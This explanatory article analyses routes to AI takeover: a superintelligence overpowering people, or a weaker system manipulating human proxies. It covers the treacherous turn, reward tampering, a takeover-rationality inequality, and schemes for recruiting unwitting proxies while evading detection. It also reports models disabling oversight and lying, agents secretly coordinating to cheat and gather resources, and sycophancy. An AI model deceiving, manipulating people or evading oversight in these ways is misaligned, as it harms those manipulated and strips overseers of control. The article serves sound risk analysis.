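# Superintelligent Takeover and Manipulation by Weaker AI Systems as Routes to Catastrophe

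## What are the two routes to catastrophe?

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain irreversible control over humanity's future. Writers on AI safety often describe two ways this could happen. A system far more capable than any human might overpower people directly, or a less capable system might gain control by persuading people to act for it.

In a typical story of direct takeover, engineers at an AI company let their best model design its successor, and let that successor design the next. After a few rounds, the newest system is better at science and strategic planning than any human. It passes its safety tests and does as its operators ask, because at that stage anything else would get it shut down. Meanwhile, it works out how to disable the world's armed forces and run power stations without human staff. Then it acts, and by the time anyone notices,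 it is too late to stop it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, lists this pattern of cooperation followed by sudden seizure among the many that experts have proposed.

Catastrophe through manipulation does not require a superintelligent AI. Suppose a chatbot that is pleasant company but mediocre at many other things has gained a following. Some of its users are engineers, one works for a legislator, and one knows how to make things spread on social media. They would never have met without it, and they trust each other because they all trust it. Sometimes at its suggestion and sometimes on their own initiative, they find it more computing power, introduce it to a politician who normally avoids computers, and discredit people who want it switched off. A reader's comment on the essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will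 Do* describes a similar case, with an AI that the commenter calls "likeable but not-necessarily-smart". Tadepalli (2026) makes the general point in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that an AI that cannot yet act in the world by itself could persuade people to act for it. People who do so, knowingly or not, are its human proxies.

### Superintelligence, weaker systems and misalignment

Superintelligence means an AI system that substantially surpasses the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, including strategy and science. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that such a system could wipe out humanity, uses a stricter definition that covers all capacities, including military and economic ones. Some of the experts whom Amadori and colleagues survey expect superintelligence to then quickly surpass the combined intelligence of humanity. The gap between these definitions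 is wide, because a system that can outplan the best human strategist may not be able to outplan several billion people who already control the armies and the power grid.

A weaker system is any AI system below superintelligence. This includes every AI system in use in December 2026, and some of them are formidable. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a look back at the year since the book of that name, recount that by March 2026 the AI company Anthropic had found hacking ability on the level of a nation state in its model Mythos. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI hacked into other companies. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found in experiments covering 18,978 conversations that AI also beats expert humans at changing minds in text conversations.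 The abilities are uneven, though, and Tadepalli finds no sign so far that this persuasive skill carries over outside the experiments.

Both scenarios assume misalignment, a system's pursuit of goals that its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) explains how training can produce it. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want, or the model may draw the wrong general lesson from its training data. Even simple cases of misalignment can involve misplaced persuasion. In one experiment the report cites, AI systems trained on human feedback about their answers got better at convincing evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

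A takeover would require more than misaligned goals. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control, which they define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely difficult or impossible to regain. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and people must have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. The first two conditions are separate because a system's abilities are weak evidence of what it tends to do unasked. The opportunity differs between the two routes, since a system trying to overpower people needs access to computer networks, laboratories or weapons, while one that works through people may need only regular conversations with the right ones.

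Loss of control is also broader than takeover, since a system could escape its operators without ruling anyone. It can even happen without an escape. In gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without any system planning to seize power.

### Against people or through them

The usual contrast between the two routes combines two questions that are better kept separate. The first is how capable the system is. The second is whether it succeeds by overpowering or bypassing people, or by getting them to do what it cannot or would rather not do itself.

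The two routes overlap in Amadori and colleagues' survey, where manipulation appears in two groups of expert views. Experts who expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence see manipulation as one way it could escape, along with breaking out of confinement and becoming too useful to switch off. Those who expect AI to take over human tasks without upending the world order see manipulation mostly as something people do with AI, such as running propaganda tailored to each reader. Neither view fits a weaker system that manipulates people on its own initiative well, but a remark the survey quotes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggests this possibility. He expects AI to be superhuman at persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence.

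They also quote Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, who defines the defeat of humanity as a state in which everyone could be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained, and explicitly excludes subtle manipulation. Elsewhere Karnofsky lists manipulating human psychology among the things an AI might do to bring about such a defeat. The two statements are compatible because the definition describes an outcome and the list describes ways an AI might reach it. Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating manipulation as an alternative to defeat when it could be a way of causing it.

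A superintelligence might well prefer to work through people. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that it could back many human proxies, drop those who make no progress, and help the rest take over a nation, much as Lenin or Bonaparte did without any AI. The author does not expect events to go this way, because a superintelligence would probably have quicker options. The example is meant to show that such a takeover is possible, since humans have already done it.

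Weaker systems have already acted both against people and through them on a small scale. The hacking of July 2026 is an example of acting against people. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident from the same summer in which a model tried to act through a person. While trying to solve a cyber security challenge, the model turned to social engineering, which means tricking people instead of attacking machines. It tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code.

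| | Against people | Through people |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Imagined: it builds weapons that no army can counter (Amadori and colleagues) | Imagined: it picks ambitious humans and helps them take over a nation (*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*) |
| Weaker system | Real, July 2026: agents hack into other companies (Yudkowsky and colleagues) | Real, summer 2026: a model tries to talk a software maintainer into accepting malicious code (AISI) |

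Neither of the real cases was an attempt at takeover, and they are evidence about methods more than about danger on a global scale. But they show that an AI system's methods are only loosely tied to its capability. The model in the AISI incident was doing a technical task when it started trying to influence a person, presumably because that person was in the way.

### What counts as manipulation

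Persuasion is changing what people believe, want or do through communication, by fair or unfair means. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Bengio and colleagues contrast it with rational persuasion, in which honest and rational arguments bring someone to authentically endorse a new belief. They say a manipulated person lacks full awareness or understanding of the influence. They acknowledge that researchers disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence in practice.

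The meaning of "persuasion" also varies, which matters when comparing studies. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) uses it for both rational persuasion and manipulation, and notes that some writers also include force and threats while others limit the word to rational argument. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon uses the stricter sense in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), where persuasion means giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject, and is distinct from manipulation.

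*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) accepts the broad definition of manipulation but adds that it deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and human autonomy. "Deliberately" is awkward to apply to a machine, because people disagree about whether language models intend anything, and some of the harm comes from products that nobody designed to deceive. A definition based only on how the influence works avoids that disagreement.

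### How good would the persuasion have to be?

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, proposes four admittedly crude tiers of persuasive ability:

- Median human: what an ordinary person can manage.
- Median professional: a salesperson making sales, say, or a diplomat in a negotiation.
- Peak human: Henry Kissinger or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy, Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion.
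- Superhuman: meaningfully better than the peak human tier on several important dimensions.

Besides winning arguments, the scale covers building relationships, directing attention, inventing ideologies, and changing what people think everyone else is about to do. For example, a plotter who convinces each general that the others support a coup may make that belief come true without arguing for the coup. Crude coercion, such as a robot pointing a gun, does not count. On this broad reading, Linch placed the AI systems of September 2026 between the median human and the median professional, well below what text experiments alone would suggest.

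*Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) defines the top tier of persuasion as an AI substantially better at politics than Clinton or at diplomacy than Zhou. This standard doesn't require hypnosis or an argument that nobody could resist, since people like Clinton and Zhou got their results by using ordinary means unusually well.

*Persuasion as Market Making* (Binder, 2026) describes one such means, which involves no deception. The easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that serves both their interests and yours, then show them the evidence. Lyndon Johnson did this in the US Senate. Seniority largely decided who sat on which committee, so many senators held seats they did not much want. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as potential trades, found swaps that left senators better off, and gained influence in return. It made little difference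 that many of them disliked and distrusted him.

An AI could search for such deals among far more people, and each deal would bring it information and access that help it find the next. Each person who accepts gains something. They may also wish the AI were not becoming so powerful, but refusing means giving up the benefit while doing almost nothing to stop others from accepting. Binder therefore regards honest persuasion as a lower limit on how persuasive an AI could be, and expects that limit to be well above human level for a sufficiently intelligent system. The Senate example is an imperfect comparison because Johnson held an office that let him influence other people's careers, and an AI would first have to acquire a comparable position. Binder answers that people bring their problems to whoever is known for solving them.

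Trusted advice is another ordinary means of manipulation. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that tells a leader a longtime adviser is secretly working against them, and produces supporting evidence. The claim is somewhat far-fetched, but a leader who relies on the AI every day might well believe it. According to the post, an AI probably wouldn't need to be persuasive enough to convince people that 1+1=3.

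### Whose ends the manipulation serves

When an AI system manipulates someone, it may be pursuing its own ends, as takeover scenarios require. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory examples in which models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done.

In other cases, a person uses the AI to manipulate people. All the outside reports that AISI collects are of this kind. State-linked groups have used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers in Western companies, and extremist groups have used it to scale up recruitment. If manipulation like this grew into a catastrophe, it would not be an AI takeover, because the people behind it would end up with the power.

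Sometimes nobody intends the influence. Bengio and colleagues cite several studies which found that AI products optimised for user engagement, including some AI companions, can foster psychological dependence and reinforce harmful beliefs. Linch counts sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear, as this kind of persuasion, because training can select for the habit without the model or anyone else choosing to flatter a particular user.

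Real incidents do not always fit clearly into one route. The model that tried to influence the software maintainer was pursuing a task people had set, but by means nobody had approved, so its behavior could reasonably be classed as misalignment or as overzealousness. Cases are also harder to classify when an AI acts through a human. A politician with a gifted AI adviser will naturally think of the AI as a tool, and would still think so after becoming the AI's tool without noticing.

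### Why the comparison matters for research

Research time is limited, and the two routes call for different work. If the main danger is a superintelligence that needs no human help, researchers need to learn how to give a system the right goals, and how to detect the wrong ones, before it becomes too capable to correct. Tests of persuasiveness would give little warning of this danger. Researchers who are more worried about a weaker system working through people have reason to measure manipulation in the models already in use and to protect its likeliest targets. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* puts the heads of AI companies first among those targets. Linch complains that many people in AI safety treat persuasion as just one of many capabilities to track, and would rank it among the most important to worry about.

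The choice also depends on the speed of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A fast takeoff would last weeks or months and leave a weaker system little time to build a following. A slow one would last years, during which people would take advice from systems that are persuasive, widely trusted and not yet superintelligent.

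## Why would a superintelligent system remove humans, and could it succeed?

The basic argument that a superintelligence would remove humans comes from white papers, mailing lists and blogs written mostly between 2005 and 2008, according to Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the typical story of direct takeover, a misaligned system cooperates until it can win. The argument is that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and hard to reach after a shutdown, so the system has reasons to gather resources and prevent a shutdown. It would remove people because they are in its way or are using something it wants.

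This argument requires that AI can become much more capable than people. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) argues that progress has no reason to stop at the human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Giving an AI ten times as much hardware can be a matter of connecting more chips, whereas evolution could not enlarge the human brain much without widening the birth canal. The paper also cites the board game Go, where within a year programs went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest.

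The example of Go makes the argument look a little stronger than it is, because a program can play itself millions of times in a few days at little cost, and nobody can rehearse a coup that way. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and helped invent the method of training AI on human feedback, doubts that this difference would protect anyone. In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he explains why even a system trained entirely inside a data center could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of controlling it.

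### From training to conflict

In an earlier talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) described how ordinary training could produce a motive for takeover. As AI takes on work that people understand poorly, developers increasingly judge it by results. The system proposes an action, someone measures the outcome, and training reinforces whatever scored well. Such a system may come to choose actions for the score they will earn, and one way to raise a score is to tamper with the measurement. A mild version is flattering the person who assigns the score. In the extreme version, AI systems together take power away from humans, who can then no longer lower the systems' scores after the fact.

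Developers will catch some of this behavior and penalize it. Christiano thinks the penalty could teach a system either to stop misbehaving or to misbehave only where nobody is likely to notice, and he finds it unclear which it would learn. Both lessons lead to the same behavior whenever people are watching.

Older versions of the argument often held that very few possible goals include human welfare, so a system will probably end up with a goal that leaves it out. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith relays researcher Ben Garfinkel's reply that most arrangements of car parts do not form a working car, but this tells us little about whether a particular car will work, because someone arranged its parts on purpose. Developers similarly choose what to reinforce. Carlsmith thinks it is an open empirical question whether they can choose well enough,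 while MIRI thinks wrong goals are very likely with anything like current methods.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system could be a threat even if its goal is strange but seemingly harmless, because very different goals lead to the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. He calls this instrumental convergence. In his example, an AI whose task is to make at least one paperclip takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists and make some spares.

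Not every goal would have this effect. Carlsmith points out that the system must care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period. An AI that has five minutes to fetch a coffee gains nothing from a takeover that needs six months. The system must also consider takeover among its possible plans and stick to the plan it chooses, which is a separate skill from choosing it. Developers are trying to build AI with most of these properties, because customers want AI that can run a company or finish a week-long coding project. But wanting a company to make money this year is very different from caring about the entire future, and Carlsmith calls this a weak point in the classic argument.

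The events of summer 2026 offer some evidence about instrumental convergence in real systems. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes hundreds of agents that worked in secret on OpenAI's infrastructure, built a communication system and began to operate as a collective. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. Nobody had asked them to do this, and it is roughly what the theory predicts. Some agents also took self-sacrificial action, which is harder to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. The theory can accommodate this because it treats survival only as a means to a goal, and a group's goal may not require each agent to survive.

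Bostrom calls an AI's switch from cooperating to seizing control the treacherous turn. If he is right to expect it, good behavior in tests is weak evidence of good goals, because a patient misaligned system would also behave well. The agents of 2026 fit this part of the argument less well. They did not wait until they could win, and several groups of them formed and disappeared one after another over the summer. Waiting is hard for an AI because it has to keep its goals through further training and strike before its developers replace it with a successor that has different goals.

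A conflict could end with a superintelligent system removing humans because people could switch it off or build a rival to it, and they also use land and energy. In a well-known line, the AI neither loves nor hates you, but can put your atoms to other uses. One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* objects that this proves too much, since people rarely share all their values with their neighbours, and history would contain far more attempts at violent takeover if such differences were a sufficient reason for it. Another commenter brings up the Neanderthals, who went extinct largely because of *Homo sapiens* without any single violent event.

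Neither comparison settles the matter. Neighbours have roughly equal power, and they keep the peace partly because fighting would hurt them and either side might lose. A superintelligence might not have that reason for restraint. But keeping humans alive could take very little of its resources, so even slight concern for them might be enough to save them. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an important point of disagreement between Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil is how far the general niceness of current AIs is a guide to the way much more powerful ones would treat us.

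### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) splits its argument into six premises about what would happen by 2070, so that readers can identify exactly where they disagree. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The argument concerns AI systems that plan their actions, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today. The last column below shows the running product of his probabilities.

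| Premise | Probability in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems do seek such power, and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
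| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the total to about 5% and called it "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but the breakdown still helps to locate disagreements. Someone who treats the first two premises as certain and keeps his other estimates gets about 10%. To get much higher, they would have to be more pessimistic than Carlsmith was in 2021 about how hard alignment is or how well people would contain the damage. Faster AI progress might justify such pessimism, but only indirectly, by leaving less time for safety work.

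A long chain of premises can also make a conclusion look less likely than it is, because each probability has to take the earlier premises as given. By the fifth premise, the reader must imagine a world in which AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while pursuing power. A reader who pictures the present world instead may give too low a number. On the other hand, people in that world would have had a very clear warning.

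Carlsmith's first premise requires only that AI systems outperform the best humans at a few important tasks, which he says include persuasion and manipulation. His total risk estimate therefore covers some takeovers by systems short of superintelligence, and people who quote it as the risk from superintelligence are interpreting it too narrowly.

### When a bid for power is rational

Carlsmith later decided that his 2021 report had been "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the trade-offs an AI would face. Even a misaligned system that wants power might decide that going for it was a bad idea. His later framework compares the AI's favorite plan for taking over with its favorite plan that doesn't involve taking over. The choice depends on five quantities:

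- *p*: the AI's own estimate of the chance that its takeover plan would succeed.
- *A* (ambition): how much it values the world it would have after succeeding.
- *I* (inhibition): how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing.
- *F*: how it values trying and failing, which may well be negative.
- *B*: how much it values the best plan without a takeover.

If the AI weighs its options by expected value, as Carlsmith assumes for simplicity, trying is rational when

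p × (A − I) + (1 − p) × F > B

The left side is the expected value of trying, and the right side is the value of not trying. As long as success is worth more to the AI than failure, even after subtracting its inhibitions, the required chance of success is

p > (B − F) / (A − I − F)

As an illustration with invented numbers, let a successful takeover be worth 100 to the AI, its inhibitions 20 and a failed attempt −20. The required chance then depends on how much the AI could get peacefully:

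| Value of the peaceful option (B) | Chance of success needed to justify trying |
|---|---|
| 0 | More than 20% |
| 30 | More than 50% |
| 60 | More than 80% |
| 80 | No chance is high enough |

An AI with nothing to lose would attempt a takeover even with fairly poor odds, while one that could get most of what it wants by cooperating would need to be nearly certain of success. Stronger inhibitions would also raise the required chance of success. If the peaceful option is worth 30, for example, increasing the inhibitions from 20 to 50 would raise that chance from 50% to about 71%.

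The classic argument largely avoids these calculations by assuming that the AI would find takeover very easy. Bostrom calls such a position a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power so large that no opponent can stop whoever holds it. If success is practically certain, the consequences of failure hardly matter. If there are also many ways to succeed, the AI can choose one that its inhibitions don't rule out. The inequality then reduces to A > B, and the slightest preference for ruling the world is enough. This is why Bostrom's AI can take over the world for the sake of one paperclip. Carlsmith suspects that many people dismiss takeover because they doubt that any AI will be that powerful, and that they would worry much more if they accepted that one will be.

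Developers have more ways to prevent takeover by less powerful AI systems. They could make cooperation more attractive, instil inhibitions, or make takeover less likely to succeed. Carlsmith hopes such systems could also help people prepare for stronger ones, for example by doing alignment research. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* doubts that an AI capable enough to be useful for this would still prefer to help. The commenter expects it to choose plans that look benign but give it an advantage. The peaceful option would then be partly a preparation for takeover, so a high value of B would be less reassuring than it looks.

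The inequality also depends on the AI's own estimate of its chances of success. Carlsmith assumes that this estimate is reasonably accurate, but a system could overestimate its chances and attempt a takeover that was bound to fail. Such an attempt might still kill many people. If it failed in time, it would also provide very clear evidence of misalignment.

Several AIs acting together may succeed where one would fail, but if their goals differ they have to divide the gains, which makes success worth less to each of them. Carlsmith notes that this case has received much less attention in the classic argument than the case of a single dominant system.

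### Could it win by force?

Everything so far leaves open how high *p* could be. Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, expects it to be low for any plan that involves defeating the world's militaries. He once commanded a US company with roughly $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment, and thinks a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. He takes the escapes and hacking of 2026 seriously but doubts they are the first stage of a military overthrow. In his account, an AI would have to seize existing weapons, build its own, get human forces to stand down, or combine these approaches.

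An AI would have difficulty seizing weapons because most of them are not connected to anything it could hack. The US military has more than two million troops and about 750 bases abroad. Its equipment is generally physically secured, operated by people and disconnected from the internet. Even drones sold as "AI-enabled" mostly have human pilots and use narrow AI, and someone has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

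An AI could seize the arsenal much more easily if the military replaced it with autonomous weapons, but Steckler thinks this would take a long time. The Defense Department ran part of its nuclear command and control on 8-inch floppy disks until 2019. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about thirty years after machine guns had made them obsolete. But the Second World War led the army to mechanise within a few years, so peacetime procurement may be a poor guide to what a government would do if it thought it was losing an arms race.

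An AI that built its own weapons could avoid depending on the Pentagon's purchasing decisions, but it would still need autonomous factories, control of someone else's automated factories, or a large number of people willing to make weapons for it. Steckler expects physical bottlenecks like these to take substantial time to resolve, while the world becomes more alert to AI risks. A weapons factory is also hard to hide and easy to bomb. *A critique of AI takeover scenarios* argues more broadly that discussions of AI takeover tend to skip practical obstacles, such as governments' ability to freeze bank accounts or blockade territory that an AI openly held.

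An AI could avoid fighting if it got armed forces to stand down. It might threaten or persuade leaders into giving the order, or gain control of something as dangerous as the US nuclear arsenal, so that resistance seemed too risky. But an order only works if subordinates obey it, and officers who receive one as strange as surrendering to a computer program may want to hear it from someone in person. An AI seeking control of the whole world would also need to deal with several nuclear powers, since a US surrender would not bind China.

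Steckler concedes that no single obstacle is insurmountable. He argues from "compounding unlikelihood", meaning that the scenario is improbable because many improbable things would have to happen. This reasoning is sound for the steps within one plan, but an AI could have several plans and need only one to work. If there were three independent ways to win and each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work would be about 27%. An AI could also combine plans, perhaps by seizing a few weapons and using them to make its threats credible. Steckler's argument therefore gives much stronger support for the claim that takeover would be difficult with today's military than for the claim that the overall chance is tiny.

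### When AI already runs the factories

In a 2023 talk, Christiano described a future in which AI would have to seize little because people would already have given it control. AI systems would design and run factories, warehouses and data centers, operate robots and write most computer code. They would also do most of the monitoring of other AI systems and fight any wars. Christiano thinks that if all of these systems wanted to disempower humanity, they would probably succeed.

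AI systems that could take over might not try. Even in Christiano's optimistic futures, AI systems reach a point where together they could take over, but they don't want to. He would like people to wait until they have good reason to be confident of that. He also conceded that if every deep learning system of 2023 had turned on people at once, humanity would probably have been fine.

Steckler and Christiano disagree mainly about what governments and companies will hand over to AI next, and less about today's weapons. Steckler quotes Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher who investigated the OpenAI incident, describing one path to takeover. A rogue swarm of agents gains control of an AI company and the development of its future systems. Governments and militaries come to depend fully on those systems, and the swarm can then seize physical power. Steckler's examples of slow military change are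 evidence against this path, but they apply less to civilian factories and infrastructure, which may adopt AI faster and which supply armies with fuel and spare parts.

This reply to Steckler is strongest if takeoff is slow, because widespread reliance takes years to develop. In a fast takeoff, an AI would find the world's weapons and factories more or less as they are now. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises a scenario from Christiano's 2026 interview that could unfold within 6 to 12 months. Rogue agents gain effective control of the company that built them and copy themselves out of it. Billions of superhumanly capable copies then take control of internet-based infrastructure and overthrow the US government. Steckler finds it hardest to believe that an AI could get from controlling the internet to overthrowing the government, and in a scenario this fast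 it would have little time to acquire physical power gradually.

### Methods nobody can foresee

A superintelligence might not use any of the methods on Steckler's list. The book that Yudkowsky and colleagues revisited in September 2026 presents one possible extinction scenario, involving an AI called Sable, and holds that a contest with a superintelligence would not be close. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes on a video version, mentions a global pandemic that comes in several waves. A pandemic doesn't have to defeat an army in battle, so most of Steckler's points about helicopters and bases would not apply.

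The general claim is that people cannot expect to foresee what a much more intelligent opponent would do, just as a chess beginner can be sure of losing to a grandmaster without being able to predict a single move. This is a good reason not to treat a list of known methods as complete. But the beginner is sure of losing because grandmasters have a long record of beating beginners from equal positions. A weaker player can win with a large enough head start, and humans would start with control of nearly all the resources.

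Critics also complain that the claim cannot be tested. The company Mechanize makes this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book in a piece that *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* reproduces with comments. Mechanize faults the book for offering theory, parables and the story of Sable where readers might expect evidence. Defenders reply, correctly, that an argument about a future event can be sound without experiments, but this doesn't tell us how much confidence to place in a premise such as "it will find a way". If defenders can answer every obstacle by saying the AI would choose a different method, no fact about obstacles could count against the premise.

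Nobody can safely test the whole claim, because a successful demonstration would be the catastrophe, but researchers could test smaller versions in simulated conflicts. Before each conflict, experts could list every way they think the weaker side might win. Researchers could then have increasingly capable AI systems play that side and count how often they win by a method not on the list. They could also vary the starting resources to see how large a disadvantage extra ability can overcome. The claim would deserve more weight if more capable systems kept winning from worse positions by unexpected methods, while Steckler's view would look better if physical resources continued to decide the outcome.

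A simulation can only include the physics and biology its designers know, so it might miss the discoveries that worry people most. It would still be more informative than arguing by analogy. A system's motives for attempting a takeover may be easier to study than its ability to succeed. Christiano said in 2023 that if reward hacking and deceptively good behavior are real problems, researchers will probably see clear experimental evidence of them in advance.

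For now, the possibility of unforeseen methods is a reason to put the chance of success above zero, but not near 100%. The classic argument can ignore the consequences of failure and the system's inhibitions only if success is nearly certain.

### Why win by force if persuasion would do?

A superintelligence able to win a war might not start one. Alex Kastner, a contributor to the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote a scenario in which a superintelligence called Agent-5 helps a chief executive rise to political power. Kastner cut a military coup from an earlier draft after deciding that an AI able to control robots well enough to defeat the military could probably do something less heavy-handed. In the revised version, Agent-5 influences people across the internet with messages tailored to each of them, and the chief executive takes credit for the benefits Agent-5 seems to bring.

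Carlsmith's framework suggests why an AI might prefer persuasion to force. He compares taking over a flourishing kingdom with taking over one you had to destroy with nuclear weapons. In the earlier illustration, suppose the peaceful option is worth 30 and a war would cut the value of success from 100 to 70. The AI would need a 71% chance of winning to justify fighting, but only a 50% chance of success if it used persuasion and left the world intact. Failure could also do the AI less harm, because failed political campaigns are normal events, unlike failed robot uprisings. If failure did the AI no harm at all, the required chance would fall to about 38%.

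Persuasion has drawbacks for an AI. It takes time, during which developers may replace the system or a rival may overtake it. People who have been persuaded can also change their minds again. An AI with little time might therefore still choose force, or use persuasion only until it has the weapons it needs. Steckler's third approach, convincing militaries to stand down, depends partly on persuasion.

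Kastner's chief executive starts with power and prestige, which give him a large head start. Kastner tentatively thinks that, with that advantage, Agent-5 might not need to be superhuman at politics. It could have a good chance of succeeding if it matched the best human politicians, knew in detail what everyone involved wanted, and could coordinate its influence over all of them. An AI could conceivably do all of that before it became superintelligent.

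## How could a weaker system gain control through people?

A weaker system would have to get most of its power from people who already have some or could acquire it, because it cannot build weapons that no army could counter. It could help ambitious people rise, become the adviser that existing leaders rely on, or slowly change what the public wants. Humans have done all of this to one another for centuries, so these plans are easier to believe than an unknown superweapon, and there is a historical record to check them against.

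Running many copies might make up for some of the skill a weaker system lacks. Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could still have the advantage if they came to outnumber people, control more resources and coordinate. A chatbot with a political consultant's talent can talk to millions of people in an afternoon, while the consultant can serve only a few clients well. If the chatbot's copies share a goal, they can run those conversations as a single campaign.

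### Backing ambitious people

The AI in *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* would support its human proxies roughly as an investor supports start-ups, helping the more successful ones with strategy and speeches. Once a proxy ran a government, the AI could get things built by asking for them. The essay points out that twentieth-century dictators had enough power for this. Stalin, for example, got the atomic bomb even though he had to work within a political system. Modern surveillance should also make it easier for a future dictator to catch subordinates who disobey.

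To gain control through people, a weaker system would need roughly the abilities of a good campaign manager. It would have to judge character, give sound political advice for years and remember what it had told each person. On Linch's scale, the AI systems of 2026 fall short of this, though not hopelessly.

The essay grew out of its author's argument with a friend, who believes the market for power is mostly efficient, so nobody can gain power easily. The friend thinks society differs from computer software because people notice strange events and push back. The author replied by naming dictators who had taken power anyway. One possible answer is that they were lucky, since many people want to rule their country and history remembers those who were around when a war or an economic collapse gave them an opening. The essay accepts that luck played a part, but notes that Lenin and Hitler wrote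 about their plans years in advance. It argues that such planning must help, because it is rare in the population but much more common among dictators.

Planning probably does help, but a planner's chances may still be low. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one person in 10 million becomes a dictator, one in 1,000 plans for it as deliberately as Lenin did, and half of all dictators are planners. A planner is then 500 times as likely to succeed as the average person, but still has only a one in 20,000 chance. An AI that picked planners at random would need about 14,000 of them for an even chance that at least one would succeed. Good advice and careful selection would reduce that number, but we cannot estimate by how much from the history of dictators.

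A large group of proxies is also hard to keep secret. If each of the 14,000 had one chance in 1,000 of exposing the scheme, the chance that nobody exposed it would be less than one in a million. The AI could protect itself by not telling the proxies about the scheme. A man whose chatbot encourages him to run for office would have nothing suspicious to report. Only someone who could compare many conversations would see a pattern, and in practice that is the company running the AI.

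The company, the plan's biggest weakness, could also replace the AI before its chance comes. AI companies often replace a model within a year or two, and its successor may have no information about the proxies. This weakens the essay's argument that an AI could wait, as Lenin did through years of failure before the First World War gave him his chance. The most useful recruits may also be the hardest to get. The commenter who imagined a likeable chatbot with a team of talented followers noticed that young engineers and security experts seem surprisingly resistant to becoming attached to AI.

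An AI could save time by recruiting someone who is already powerful, such as the head of an AI company, but that person would still have to deal with the government. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. Routes that involve a company leader alone account for only about 8%, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. These are one person's rough guesses about a different danger. But if a chief executive with an obedient superintelligence would have trouble overcoming the government, one with a weaker AI would probably have more.

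### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes the best-known historical argument that a small advantage can be enough to take control. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Cortés took the emperor hostage and ruled through him until the city rebelled and drove the Spaniards out. He returned in 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, many of whom resented Aztec rule.

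Francisco Pizarro entered the even larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He too captured the emperor and gave orders through him, then killed him and allied with some of the Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. In several battles his opponents had more cannons than he did.

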